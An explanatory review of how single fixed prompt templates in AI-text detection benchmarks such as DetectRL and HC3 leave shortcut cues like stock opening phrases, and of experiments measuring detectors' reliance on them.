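# How templated prompts in AI-text detection benchmarks create shortcuts for detectors

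## How detection benchmarks are built, and how a fixed prompt leaves a shortcut

A detector of machine-generated text is a classifier that takes a passage and returns a score for how likely it is that a language model wrote it. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of human and machine texts whose origin is known, and detectors score very high on them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, cite competition entries above 97% accuracy and a reported figure of more than 99.9% on scientific abstracts by GPT models. They find this hard to reconcile with the steady improvement of language models over the same years, which should have made detection harder.

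Benchmark builders usually generate machine texts by writing one prompt for each domain, such as news or film reviews, and sending it to a model thousands of times with only a title or a question changed. The resulting texts share features that come from the prompt. A detector can score well by recognising those features without having learned much about machine writing in general.

### From a human text to a labelled pair

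The benchmark paper *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) started with human texts, sampling roughly 2,000 documents from each of eight domains, including recipes, poems and paper abstracts. The team put each document's title into a prompt template, a fixed instruction with a slot. For abstracts, the instruction was "Write the abstract for the academic paper titled", followed by the title. Eleven models generated a response to every prompt under several generation settings. The team then removed the prompts, discarded failed outputs and balanced the set so that each human document had one counterpart for every combination of model and setting.

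Other domains need other slots. The multilingual benchmark *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) used a Reddit question to obtain an answer, and a paper's title and abstract to obtain a peer review. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) used a ready-made summary for news articles. General web pages have no summary field, so it used the first two sentences of the human text, cut to at most 40 words. Labelling takes no extra work, because the builder knows where each text came from. The last step is to split the texts into training, development and test sets. For each domain and model, *M4* set aside 500 human and 500 machine texts for development and the same number for testing, and kept the rest, typically 2,000 of each, for training.

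The extracted title keeps the human and machine texts on the same topics. Without it, the human half of a dataset might be about physics and the machine half about cooking, and a detector could tell them apart by subject. Keeping the wording around the title constant makes it easier to compare models. Perrone and Romano gave all four of their models the same templates because wording affects a model's behaviour. If each model had a separate prompt, they couldn't tell whether a difference in detectability came from the model or the prompt.

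Benchmark builders probably also use a single prompt to save work, since each extra template requires another full set of machine texts. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) used six kinds of prompt with seven models on four sets of human texts, producing 504,000 machine texts for 12,000 human ones. A single prompt would have required 84,000.

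### What the template holds fixed

A piece of notation makes the problem easier to see. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection*, write a model's output as

g = G(t, a, x)

where G is the model's generation function, t the wording of the task, a any additional instructions, and x the content for this particular text. In their example, the question "Why is it unpleasant to hear music that's out of tune?" stands between the words "Question:" and "Answer:". The surrounding words are t, the question is x, and a is empty. A builder could fill a with a remark about tone or with a persona. The detector receives only g, so a reliable one should return the right label whatever t, a and x were.

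Park and colleagues observe that datasets commonly use a single t and a single a for each task and vary only x. The machine-written half of a domain then consists of G(t₀, a₀, x₁), G(t₀, a₀, x₂) and so on. A template that stays the same for a whole domain is a uniform prompt, and whatever fills its slot is the context variable. Some builders add a second slot for a requested length. A domain with thousands of titles has many values of x but only one t and one a, whereas people who use language models outside the benchmark phrase their requests in many different ways.

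Some datasets are exceptions and use several prompts. Wang and colleagues wrote between two and eight for each generator, including some for an answer "like I am five years old" and others for formal academic prose. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes a dataset with three prompts per task. One of them makes ChatGPT's film reviews read as much more casual than the other two do. The film and the model are the same, so the change in register comes from t and a.

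*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The term also refers to the feature behind such a rule, which predicts the label inside a dataset but not outside it. Park and colleagues call a shortcut prompt-specific when it exists because the machine texts came from one particular prompt.

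Researchers had found a closely related problem in language inference some years earlier. To build two large datasets, researchers had shown crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one sentence that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one that did neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the sentences the workers had written. It still chose the right label for about 67% of one dataset and 53% of the other, compared with roughly 35% for always guessing the most common label. They suspected that the framing of the writing task had pushed workers into a few habits, such as using "not" to contradict.

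### Kinds of repetition

Opening phrases are the easiest to spot. A chat model often begins its answer with a remark to the user, such as "Here is the abstract". In *Contamination in Generated Text Detection Benchmarks*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) found such remarks at the start of most of one model's texts in DetectRL, a benchmark with a uniform prompt for each domain. They also found words that had leaked from the prompt into the answer. For instance, when asked to write an abstract for a given article title, a model may include the words "abstract" and "article title", which someone writing a real abstract has little reason to use.

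A model may also refuse a prompt, such as a request for a fictional negative review, and apologise in the same standard sentences each time. If the builder keeps these refusals, they enter the machine class as if they were reviews. The share of refusals varies a good deal between benchmarks. Perrone and Romano matched a refusal pattern in only 0.08% of their generated texts.

A repeated order of ideas is harder to see than a repeated phrase. Dingfelder and Riess link the repetitive structure of each model's outputs to the use of the same task throughout a domain. One prompt for abstracts might yield many texts that open with the importance of the field, announce a method and close with implications, all in the same even tone. Searching for fixed strings removes lead-ins and refusals but not this kind of pattern.

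Length can also distinguish machine texts from human ones. With no length in the prompt, GPT-3's texts in RAID averaged 186 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 379 for the human documents. Many builders therefore put a target length in the prompt, but this only partly helps. Perrone and Romano specified a word-count range that matched the human source, and the direct generations still averaged 237 words, against 297 for the human texts. Length is perhaps a problem less often than suspected, though, since Voznyuk and Grabovoy found it to be a notable cue in only two of ten collections of scientific texts.

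Line breaks and double spaces can differ between human and machine texts when benchmark builders process the two differently, whatever the prompt was.

Not every trait that machine texts share is a shortcut. If models use longer words than people do under any prompt, then word length is a fair cue, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat a gap in average word length between human and machine abstracts as a real difference of style. But in a dataset with one template, a trait of the model and a trait of the prompt look the same, because both appear in nearly all the machine texts and in few of the human ones.

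### What a single cue can do to a score

How much this matters depends partly on the detector. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to labelled human and machine texts, often a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa with a classification layer on top. Fitting favours any feature that separates the labels, including shortcuts. A zero-shot detector uses no labelled training texts. It scores a passage by a language model's probabilities, for example by treating low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probability to the wording. A zero-shot detector cannot learn a template's patterns from training data, but its benchmark score may still be too high if many of the machine texts consist of stock phrases that are easy to detect.

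Both kinds of detector need a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly labels as machine-generated. Because false accusations are harmful, Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that this rate is 5%, and Perrone and Romano use 1%. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so chance performance is 0.5. Macro-F1, which is calculated from verdicts, is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A class's F1 score combines precision (the share of texts labeled as that class that belong to it) with recall (the share of texts in that class that are labeled correctly).

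A shortcut can make a detector score much higher on a benchmark than it would elsewhere. In a hypothetical benchmark, suppose that 95% of the machine texts and 1% of the human texts begin with a certain phrase. A detector that checks only for this phrase correctly classifies 95% of the machine texts and 99% of the human texts, so its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is 97%. Now suppose that people outside the benchmark prompt the same model in their own ways, and only 20% of the resulting texts begin with the phrase. If the rate in human texts stays at 1%, the same detector's balanced accuracy falls to (20 + 99) / 2 = 59.5%.

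| Invented example, equal numbers of human and machine texts | In the benchmark | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts detected | 95% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 59.5% |
| AUROC (ties count half) | 0.97 | 0.595 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The false positive rate does not change. Someone who tested this detector only on human essays would find it as reliable as reported, even though it misses four in five machine texts. The table shows the drop for a detector that relies only on the phrase. A real detector normally uses other features too, so its detection rate would fall less.

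### Why a random split does not reveal the problem

Holding out a test set, the standard protection against a classifier that has memorised its training data, does not protect against this shortcut. If we shuffle 2,500 machine texts from the invented benchmark and set 500 aside for testing, about 1,900 of the 2,000 training texts and about 475 of the test texts will contain the phrase. The test texts are new to the detector, but they come from the same template as the 2,000 it trained on. Dingfelder and Riess note that in DetectRL, too, the same patterns occur to a similar extent in the training and test data.

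Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the general point with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures from the same source can distinguish between them. More training data of the same kind would not have helped. Similarly, adding 10,000 titles to a detection benchmark but keeping the same prompt template only produces more texts with the same patterns.

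A test for the shortcut has to change the prompt, and preferably nothing else. Comparisons between existing datasets rarely meet this condition. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) reports one such comparison on texts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum. In one dataset the models continued a given text, and in the other they wrote direct replies. Detectors trained on each dataset were tested on the other. Their performance depended heavily on whether the training and test texts came from matching models, and appeared to depend less on the form of the prompt. This is some evidence that the prompt is not the main obstacle to generalisation, but separately built datasets can differ in many other ways.

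Xia and colleagues set out a cleaner design, the cross-prompt test. A detector is trained on texts that one model produced from one prompt in one domain, then tested on texts from the same model and domain but different prompts. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the change of prompt.

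## DetectRL: one prompt per domain and the opening phrases that followed

A cross-prompt test needs newly generated texts, but a careful reader can find some of a benchmark's shortcuts by eye, as happened with DetectRL. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) designed *DetectRL* to be more realistic than earlier benchmarks, which in their view had ignored how people prompt models, revise texts and make spelling mistakes. A year later, Dingfelder and Riess searched 56,000 of its machine-generated texts for refusals, lead-ins and leaked prompt words. Their search patterns matched 20,325 texts (36%).

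### Four domains, four models, eleven settings

Wu and colleagues took 2,800 human texts, all predating ChatGPT, from each of four domains: arXiv abstracts, BBC news articles, stories from an online writing community, and Yelp reviews. Four chat models from 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude-instant, PaLM-2-bison and Llama-2-70b) each generated 700 texts per domain.

DetectRL used one prompt per domain, each with two slots. One slot set the number of sentences, which matched the human text. The other held the material to write from. For abstracts this was the title, for news a summary, and for stories the idea that the human author had worked from. For reviews it was the first sentence of the human review, which the model had to continue. The abstract prompt began "Given the academic article title, write an academic article abstract with", followed by the number of sentences and the title.

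These texts form the direct setting. Wu and colleagues added ten more settings, which they call attacks, to imitate real use and make detection harder.

| Group | Settings |
|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Show the model three human-written examples before the request; or have it first describe what marks human writing and then write that way |
| Paraphrase attacks | Rewrite the text with DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing; have a chat model polish it; translate it into Chinese and back |
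| Perturbation attacks | Introduce errors and substitutions at the level of characters, words or sentences |
| Data mixing | Combine sentences from several models; replace a quarter of the sentences with human ones |

DetectRL includes prompt attacks, so Wu and colleagues list varied prompts among the things it tests. The examples shown to the model in these attacks change from text to text, but the request that follows them is again a template.

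### Five patterns and their frequency

Dingfelder and Riess first read through part of the data and noted phrases that kept recurring. They then wrote regular expressions, which are search patterns that match a whole family of strings, and counted the matches. Their expression for opening phrases is roughly

`Voici un|Here is|Here are|Here's|Sure[,!]?\s?here`

The vertical bars mean "or", and a question mark makes the item before it optional, so the last alternative matches "Sure here" as well as "Sure, here". "Voici un" is French for "here is a".

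Opening phrases are one of five types, along with refusals, task descriptions, domain words and speaker labels. Refusals contain stock sentences such as "I apologize, upon further reflection", or a statement that the writer is only a language model. Task descriptions say what the model did. For example, a model asked to polish a text may add that it has improved the grammar and spelling, and one expression matches "grammar" followed within about 40 characters by "spelling". Domain words are terms from the prompt, such as "article title" or "review's first sentence". Speaker labels come from PaLM, which sometimes printed a label such as "assistant" in brackets before its answer.

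| Matches | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | Claude-instant | PaLM-2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6 | 448 | 1,703 | 27 |
| Description of the task | 9 | 79 | 38 | 520 |
| Opening phrase | 8 | 13,261 | 1,585 | 1,352 |
| Domain words | 264 | 8 | 457 | 91 |
| Speaker label | 0 | 0 | 469 | 0 |
| Total | 287 | 13,796 | 4,252 | 1,990 |
| Share of 14,000 texts | 2.1% | 98.5% | 30.4% | 14.2% |

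DetectRL has 2,800 texts per model in each setting, so 14,000 texts correspond to five settings. These were probably the settings in which a chat model wrote the final wording.

Dingfelder and Riess counted each text only once, under the first pattern it matched, so Claude's eight matches for domain words don't mean that it rarely repeated the prompt. One of Claude's abstracts begins "Here is a 10 sentence abstract for the article title", which contains domain words but counts as an opening phrase.

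The counts also include false positives, mostly among the domain words, because a news story or a review can contain the word "article" or "review" for ordinary reasons. Dingfelder and Riess filtered out these cases when they cleaned the data, but the totals above still include them. Removing them would affect ChatGPT's total most, since domain words make up 264 of its 287 matches, and would hardly change Claude's share.

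As far as Dingfelder and Riess know, nobody who had worked with DetectRL had reported the problem before. Wu and colleagues had reviewed most of the data by hand, but they mention this when discussing personal information and offensive content. Their printed examples of machine-written abstracts are by PaLM and start directly with their subject, so a reader of the paper would not have guessed how most of Claude's texts begin.

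### The model's share and the template's share

All four models received the same templates, but Claude wrote an opening phrase in 13,261 texts and ChatGPT in eight. The phrases therefore depended on the model's tendency to introduce its answers as well as on the uniform prompt. A benchmark builder who tested the prompts only on ChatGPT would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

The template did affect the wording, since Claude's openings repeat the requested number of sentences and terms such as "abstract" and "article title". With a differently worded request, Claude might still have begun with "Here is", but the rest of the sentence would probably have differed. Dingfelder and Riess generated no texts with other prompts, so their counts cannot separate the template's influence from Claude's own habits any further.

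Refusals also depended on the setting. PaLM refused 396 of 700 story requests when the prompt included human-written examples, so its story class in that setting consists largely of apologies. Dingfelder and Riess suspect that PaLM's safety rules treated something in those examples as harmful. The other models did not refuse on this scale.

An opening phrase is a shortcut even if the model would produce it under many prompts. People who pass off a generated abstract as their own have good reason to delete a line that reveals its origin, so the phrase predicts the label well in DetectRL but poorly in the cases a detector is meant to catch.

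### Which words the detector responds to

Stock phrases in the data don't prove that a detector relies on them. RoBERTa-base, the best detector in Wu and colleagues' comparison, reached an F1 score of 99.8% on Claude's texts and 99.7% on ChatGPT's. A detector can evidently score almost perfectly on DetectRL without opening phrases, so the scores alone don't show whether it uses them when they are present.

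Dingfelder and Riess therefore used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among the parts of its input. As *CHEAT* (2023), a dataset of abstracts by ChatGPT, explains, SHAP builds on Shapley values, which game theorists use to share out the credit for a joint result. For a text of n tokens, the value of token i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here f(S) is the detector's score when given only the tokens in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The result is the average change in the score from adding token i, over all orders in which the tokens could be added.

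Suppose a text has only two parts, an opening phrase and the rest, and the detector's machine score is 0.1 with neither part, 0.5 with the phrase alone, 0.3 with the rest alone and 0.9 with both. The phrase raises the score by 0.4 when added first and by 0.6 when added second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives the rest a value of 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. A real text has too many subsets of parts for an exact calculation, so SHAP approximates the values.

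Dingfelder and Riess trained one RoBERTa detector on Claude's original texts and another on a cleaned version of them. They then used SHAP to analyze how each detector classified the abstract with the "10 sentence" opening. For the detector trained on the original texts, tokens from the opening and punctuation were among the ten most important features. The other detector relied on a wider range of tokens, each of which contributed less. The comparison is informative because only the training data differ, but it covers a single text.

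*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) points out that methods like SHAP change the input and observe the prediction, without access to the training data or the detector's internal states. A high SHAP value therefore shows that a detector reacts to a phrase, but not which training texts caused the reaction or whether the phrase would be a good cue elsewhere. The values can also be hard to interpret. In *CHEAT*, the patterns associated with ChatGPT included fragments such as "tunv" and "gran".

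Doughman, Afzal and colleagues had used SHAP for a similar purpose in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024). They trained a RoBERTa detector on arXiv abstracts and versions generated by two OpenAI models. Its macro-F1 was 0.99 on ChatGPT abstracts from the same collection and 0.33 on abstracts from another dataset, some by a different model. If the classes are the same size, a detector that gives every text the same label also scores 0.33. SHAP ranked punctuation and whitespace among the most important features, and Doughman and colleagues concluded that the detector had overfitted to them.

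Dingfelder and Riess cite this result as a precedent, but the two involve different kinds of cue. An opening phrase comes from the way a chat model responds to a prompt. Dataset builders can often remove spacing differences by formatting both halves of the dataset the same way.

### Adding the phrase to human texts

For a more direct test, Dingfelder and Riess put the phrase "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title:" in front of 560 human texts. They then gave these texts to detectors trained on Claude's texts from all four domains.

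| Training data | Labelled human | Labelled machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 492 | 12.1% |
| Cleaned | 544 | 16 | 97.1% |

The detector trained on original data was right 99.9% of the time on unaltered human and machine texts. Adding eleven words changed its verdict in 88% of cases. The detector trained on cleaned data was almost unaffected, which suggests that the phrases in the training texts were the cause.

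Watermarking researchers call this kind of attack spoofing because it makes human text look machine-made. The attack is crude, since anyone who read the text would notice the added line. It is mainly useful as evidence of what the detector had learned.

The opposite case, in which a student deletes the opening line of a generated essay and hands in the rest, is probably more common in practice. Dingfelder and Riess mention plagiarism as an area where people could easily remove such signs. They do not report how many of Claude's texts from the training domains the original detector misses once the phrases are removed. The spoofing test shows that the phrase can be enough for the detector to label a text as machine-written, but it does not show that the detector needs the phrase.

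### How the cleaning worked

Dingfelder and Riess cleaned the data with the same regular expressions they used for counting. They removed refusals altogether. For the other patterns, they deleted everything from the matched phrase to the next colon or the end of the sentence. In the example above, the title and a colon follow Claude's opening, so this removes the whole lead-in and leaves the abstract.

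This rule sometimes deletes too little. If a title contains a colon, for instance, the deletion can stop there and leave half the title in the text. To find leftovers, Dingfelder and Riess trained a RoBERTa detector on the contaminated texts and ran it on the cleaned ones. They marked texts for another round of cleaning if the detector still rated them among the most likely to be machine-written. This check relies on the detector's sensitivity to the phrases, but a high rating can also come from ordinary features of a model's style, so the check probably marked some texts that were already clean.

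In other cases the rule deletes too much. Dingfelder and Riess looked for texts with very few tokens and for texts much shorter or longer than their human counterparts. The length comparison makes sense because the prompt asked for as many sentences as the human text had.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then cleaned the marked texts again. Its prompt included a few examples and an instruction to remove only the contamination, to preserve the original model's traces. If it reworded anything else, the text would contain writing from two models but be labeled with only one. Dingfelder and Riess could not check all of the more than 50,000 texts by hand and expect that some refusals and stock phrases remain.

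The uniform prompts made this procedure practical. Every direct request in a domain had the same wording, so each model's lead-ins varied little, and one short expression matched 13,261 of Claude's texts. Varied requests would probably have produced more varied lead-ins and required a longer list of expressions. The same regularity helps an attacker, who needs only a few samples to write a sentence like the one in the spoofing test.

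Dingfelder and Riess say that pattern matching easily corrects the repetitive structure that comes from uniform prompts. This is true of fixed phrases but too optimistic for a repeated order of ideas. It's better to check and adjust the prompts before generating the full dataset, as they recommend for future benchmarks and as Dugan and colleagues did by hand for RAID.

### Cleaning did not improve transfer

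If the phrases kept the detector from learning more general features, a detector trained on cleaned texts should do better on new material. Dingfelder and Riess tested this with two RoBERTa detectors, one trained on Claude's original arXiv abstracts and one on the cleaned versions. They evaluated both on texts from other domains and other models, in both original and cleaned form.

| AUROC on other domains and models | Original test texts | Cleaned test texts |
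|---|---|---|
| Trained on original abstracts | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Trained on cleaned abstracts | 0.846 | 0.854 |

Scores were slightly lower with the cleaned training data. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, both detectors caught only 16% to 18% of the machine-generated texts. Dingfelder and Riess conclude that the contamination does not affect the detector's ability to generalise.

A detector that recognised only opening phrases would have done much worse on cleaned texts than on original ones. This detector did equally well on both, so it must have learned other features too. Wu and colleagues' transfer results support this: RoBERTa-base trained on Claude's texts had an F1 score of 96.8% on ChatGPT's, where opening phrases hardly occur.

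The transfer and spoofing tests are consistent, because a detector can combine several cues and still give one of them far too much weight. The excess weight doesn't reduce accuracy in the transfer test, since the human texts in DetectRL presumably don't begin by announcing an abstract. The weakness shows only when someone adds the phrase to a human text.

The small drop after cleaning is hard to interpret. The transfer comparison covers one training domain and one generator, and Dingfelder and Riess report one figure per combination, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could be chance. Cleaning also removes refusals, so the two training sets may differ in size as well as wording.

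The experiment compares texts with and without stock phrases, but both versions come from the same template, so it doesn't test whether a detector trained on texts from many prompts would transfer better. Any repetition in structure or tone remains after cleaning and could limit both detectors equally. The test also changes the domain along with the prompt, so either change could cause a low score.

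Wu and colleagues came closer to a cross-prompt test when they trained RoBERTa-base on texts from the direct setting and tested it on texts from the prompt attacks. Its F1 score was 95.7%, compared with 97.2% for a detector trained on the prompt attacks. The small gap suggests that most of what the detector had learned from the direct setting carried over to the new prompts.

But the opening phrases could have carried over as well, and a test across prompts can detect a shortcut only if the new prompts remove it. Only 739 of Claude's 14,000 texts were not counted as having one of these phrases. If the 14,000 texts come from five settings of 2,800 each, then at least 2,061 texts in every setting, or about 74%, had one.

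### Newer models and newer benchmarks

All four of DetectRL's generators date from 2023, and Dingfelder and Riess call them outdated. The 98.5% figure describes one version of Claude under a handful of templates, so it doesn't show how often current models introduce their answers with such phrases. Dingfelder and Riess suggest regenerating the dataset with newer models and repeating the benchmark's full comparison of detectors on the cleaned texts. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so it is unclear how much DetectRL's rankings depend on the phrases.

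The Macau laboratory behind DetectRL has produced a successor, *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), with researchers at Alibaba and Xiamen University. It covers eight languages and six domains, with texts by DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), by other researchers, already uses its 12,000 English test texts to evaluate a zero-shot detector. DetectRL-X tests detectors on new domains, generators and languages, and on texts altered by paraphrasing, character errors, changes of length or requests to revise. None of its eight evaluation dimensions changes the prompt that produced the original machine text.

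Dingfelder and Riess also leave open whether other benchmarks have the same problem. Two analyses of the COLING dataset, a 2025 collection of human and machine texts, suggest that refusals and other dataset-specific cues also occur outside DetectRL. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) used SHAP to find which features mattered most to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The top features were the number of paragraphs and how well the text compresses, which is partly a measure of repetition. The classifier caught nearly all the machine texts in a test set of 10,000 but wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human ones.

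*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found refusals more directly. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, most of which respond to a narrow kind of text. On the COLING data, the feature that on average pushed a detector most strongly towards a machine verdict responded to phrases such as "As an" and "AI language model", which chat models use when they decline personal questions. One of the strongest cues for a human verdict was the digit in "URL_0", a placeholder for a deleted web link.

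## HC3: what a detector learns from a single prompt

Dingfelder and Riess could delete DetectRL's opening phrases because the phrases were short and easy to search for. If a model writes every answer in the same style because every request has the same form, there is no phrase to delete. Park and colleagues looked for this kind of shortcut in a detector trained on HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the corpus about two months after ChatGPT's launch.

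### Two sets of answers to the same questions

The English part of HC3 has 24,322 questions from five areas, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. A Chinese part adds 12,853 questions.

| Area | Source of the human answers | Questions | Human answers | ChatGPT answers | Average words, human / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General explanations | Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum (ELI5) | 17,112 | 51,336 | 16,660 | 134 / 195 |
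| Open questions | WikiQA, a question-answering dataset | 1,187 | 1,187 | 3,561 | 35 / 132 |
| Computer science | Wikipedia | 842 | 842 | 842 | 229 / 208 |
| Medicine | Medical dialogues | 1,248 | 1,248 | 1,337 | 93 / 210 |
| Finance | Posts about investment | 3,933 | 3,933 | 4,503 | 202 / 226 |

ELI5 supplies about four fifths of all the English answers, so a detector trained on HC3 mostly learns from explanations written for laypeople.

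At the time, ChatGPT was available only through its website, so Guo and colleagues used automation tools to help enter the questions there. They started a new conversation for each question because earlier messages can influence an answer. For most questions they kept only one ChatGPT answer, since repeated attempts differed very little.

For open questions, medicine and finance, Guo and colleagues sent ChatGPT only the question. For ELI5, they added "Explain like I'm five" at the end, to match what the forum's users had asked of each other. For computer science, they used Wikipedia's descriptions of concepts as the human answers and asked ChatGPT "Please explain what is [concept]".

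In Park and colleagues' notation, x changes with every question, while t and a stay the same within an area. In three of the five areas, t and a are both empty, so the prompt is just the question. Prompts can be uniform even without added wording, because a dataset builder who always sends the bare question gets the model's default style every time. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* lists HC3 as a dataset without variety in prompts, lengths or tasks.

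Guo and colleagues wrote that their conclusions apply to ChatGPT's "most general style", and that a prompt assigning ChatGPT a persona might produce text their detectors would miss.

### Four differences and a near-perfect detector

To find out how the two sets of answers differed, Guo and colleagues asked volunteers to read at least 100 groups of answers each. They identified four main differences from more than 200 volunteer comments and their own observations. ChatGPT keeps strictly to the question, whereas people drift to other topics. It gives neutral information where people give opinions, and it writes formally where they use slang and abbreviations such as "LOL". It also shows less emotion, which people often convey with punctuation such as repeated exclamation marks.

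Readers who knew ChatGPT could often recognise this style from a single answer. Frequent users identified ChatGPT's text 81% of the time, compared with 48% for people who had never heard of it. The samples were small, with around 30 questions per area and two to five readers for each.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the answers, and the detector reached an F1 score of 99.82% on complete English answers from the test set. They also checked whether it depended on what they called indicating words, such as "AI assistant" in ChatGPT's answers or "Nope" in human ones. When they deleted every sentence containing such words from the training and test data, the F1 score was still 99.79%, so, as with DetectRL, the detector did not need the stock phrases.

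Deleting the indicating words from the training answers did help on single sentences, which are harder to classify than complete answers. The F1 score of a detector trained on complete answers rose from 81.9% to 87.2%. When the words were present, the detector had apparently learned less from cues that occur in ordinary sentences.

Researchers still use HC3, although its ChatGPT answers are nearly four years old. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) uses 23,363 HC3 pairs for one half of its benchmark. The human and machine answers were matched in length to within 20%, so that a detector couldn't succeed by picking the longer text. Five fine-tuned detectors still reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on held-out HC3 answers, but all of them did worse on the other half, which contains Mistral-7B's answers to ELI5 questions. The two halves differ in both the model and the form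 of the request, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the prompt.

Other recent work uses *HC3 Plus*, which extends HC3 with tasks such as summarising and translating, again with texts by GPT-3.5. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) uses it as the in-domain benchmark. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) includes both HC3 and HC3 Plus in its training and evaluation data.

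### How fixed the four differences are

Before Park and colleagues examined the HC3 detector in 2024, there was evidence that prompts affect detection. *How You Prompt Matters!* (2023) added requirements to essay-writing prompts, each based on an aspect of essay quality and not meant to evade detection. Detectors' performance varied with the requirement, and essays written with a requirement were generally harder to detect than those written without one.

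Park and colleagues first asked whether the four differences were lasting traits of ChatGPT or depended on how Guo and colleagues had phrased their requests. They had ChatGPT answer 100 questions from each area of HC3 and kept the 394 questions it did not refuse. ChatGPT then wrote revised answers, using prompts that each described one of the differences. GPT-4 compared each revised answer with the original, in random order, and chose the one that was more human-like in that respect.

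Averaged over the five areas, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer in 94% of cases for casual style and 77% for range of topics. It did so in 44% of cases for subjectivity and 46% for emotion, slightly below the 50% expected if the revision had made no difference. Park and colleagues conclude that the differences found in HC3 do not hold under every prompt. The results support this well for casual style and range of topics, but much less well for subjectivity and emotion. They also vary by area. For emotion, GPT-4 chose the revised answer in 90% of cases on ELI5 and 8% in computer science, perhaps because computer science questions give little reason to express emotion.

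This experiment shows that ChatGPT can change its style on request, but it does not involve the detector. Park and colleagues also searched automatically for style instructions that lower the HC3 detector's score, and found some that worked for both versions of ChatGPT they tested.

A lower score alone doesn't identify the cause. The new texts might lack features that existed only under HC3's prompts, or they might resemble human writing more closely. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the detector. If it had missed the new texts because its training data came from too few prompts, adding answers from another prompt should help.

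### Retraining with one prompt or two

Park and colleagues selected 2,000 ELI5 questions that were not in HC3. For each question, they collected one human answer and two ChatGPT answers, one from a base prompt and one from a second prompt. The base prompt asked for an answer of at least 300 words and placed the question between "Question:" and "Answer:". The second prompt added style instructions that the search had found.

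They continued training the HC3 detector on three different datasets, all of which included the human answers. One also had the machine answers from both prompts, another only those from the base prompt, and the last only those from the second prompt. They also used the individual sentences of each answer as training samples, as Guo and colleagues had done in some of their experiments. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

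Park and colleagues took their test texts from further ELI5 questions, XSum news articles and Wikipedia articles in SQuAD. For the articles, they gave ChatGPT the first 30 tokens and had it continue the text. They used the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT.

They measured the results with a human score. If f(g) is the detector's machine score for a text g, expressed as a likelihood between 0 and 1, then the human score is

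hs(g) = 1 − f(g)

Park and colleagues averaged the human score over machine-written texts only, so lower is better. A score of 57.68% means that the detector rated these texts, on average, slightly more likely to be human than not. It does not mean that the detector misclassified 57.68% of them. For example, if a detector gives nine machine texts a human score of 1% and a tenth a score of 99%, the average is 10.8%, the same as if all ten had scored 10.8%. With a threshold of 50%, the detector would miss one text in the first case and none in the second.

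| Average human score on machine texts (%) | Before retraining | Both prompts | Base prompt only | Second prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June version, base-prompt texts | 4.83 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 9.44 |
| June version, second-prompt texts | 57.68 | 0.44 | 8.73 | 9.13 |
| March version, base-prompt texts | 9.50 | 0.71 | 1.65 | 11.89 |
| March version, second-prompt texts | 28.36 | 2.04 | 26.09 | 10.02 |

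Here "second-prompt texts" are texts written with style instructions from the search. Park and colleagues ran the search separately for each dataset and each version of ChatGPT, so these test texts apparently come from several lists of instructions, while the training answers all come from one. The result for both prompts is more impressive because the detectors also recognised texts written under instructions that were not in their training data.

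The detectors trained with both prompts have the lowest score in every row. Park and colleagues attribute this to each prompt biasing a detector in its own way. Answers from the second prompt conflict with the shortcuts in answers from the base prompt, so a detector trained on both has to rely on features that both sets share.

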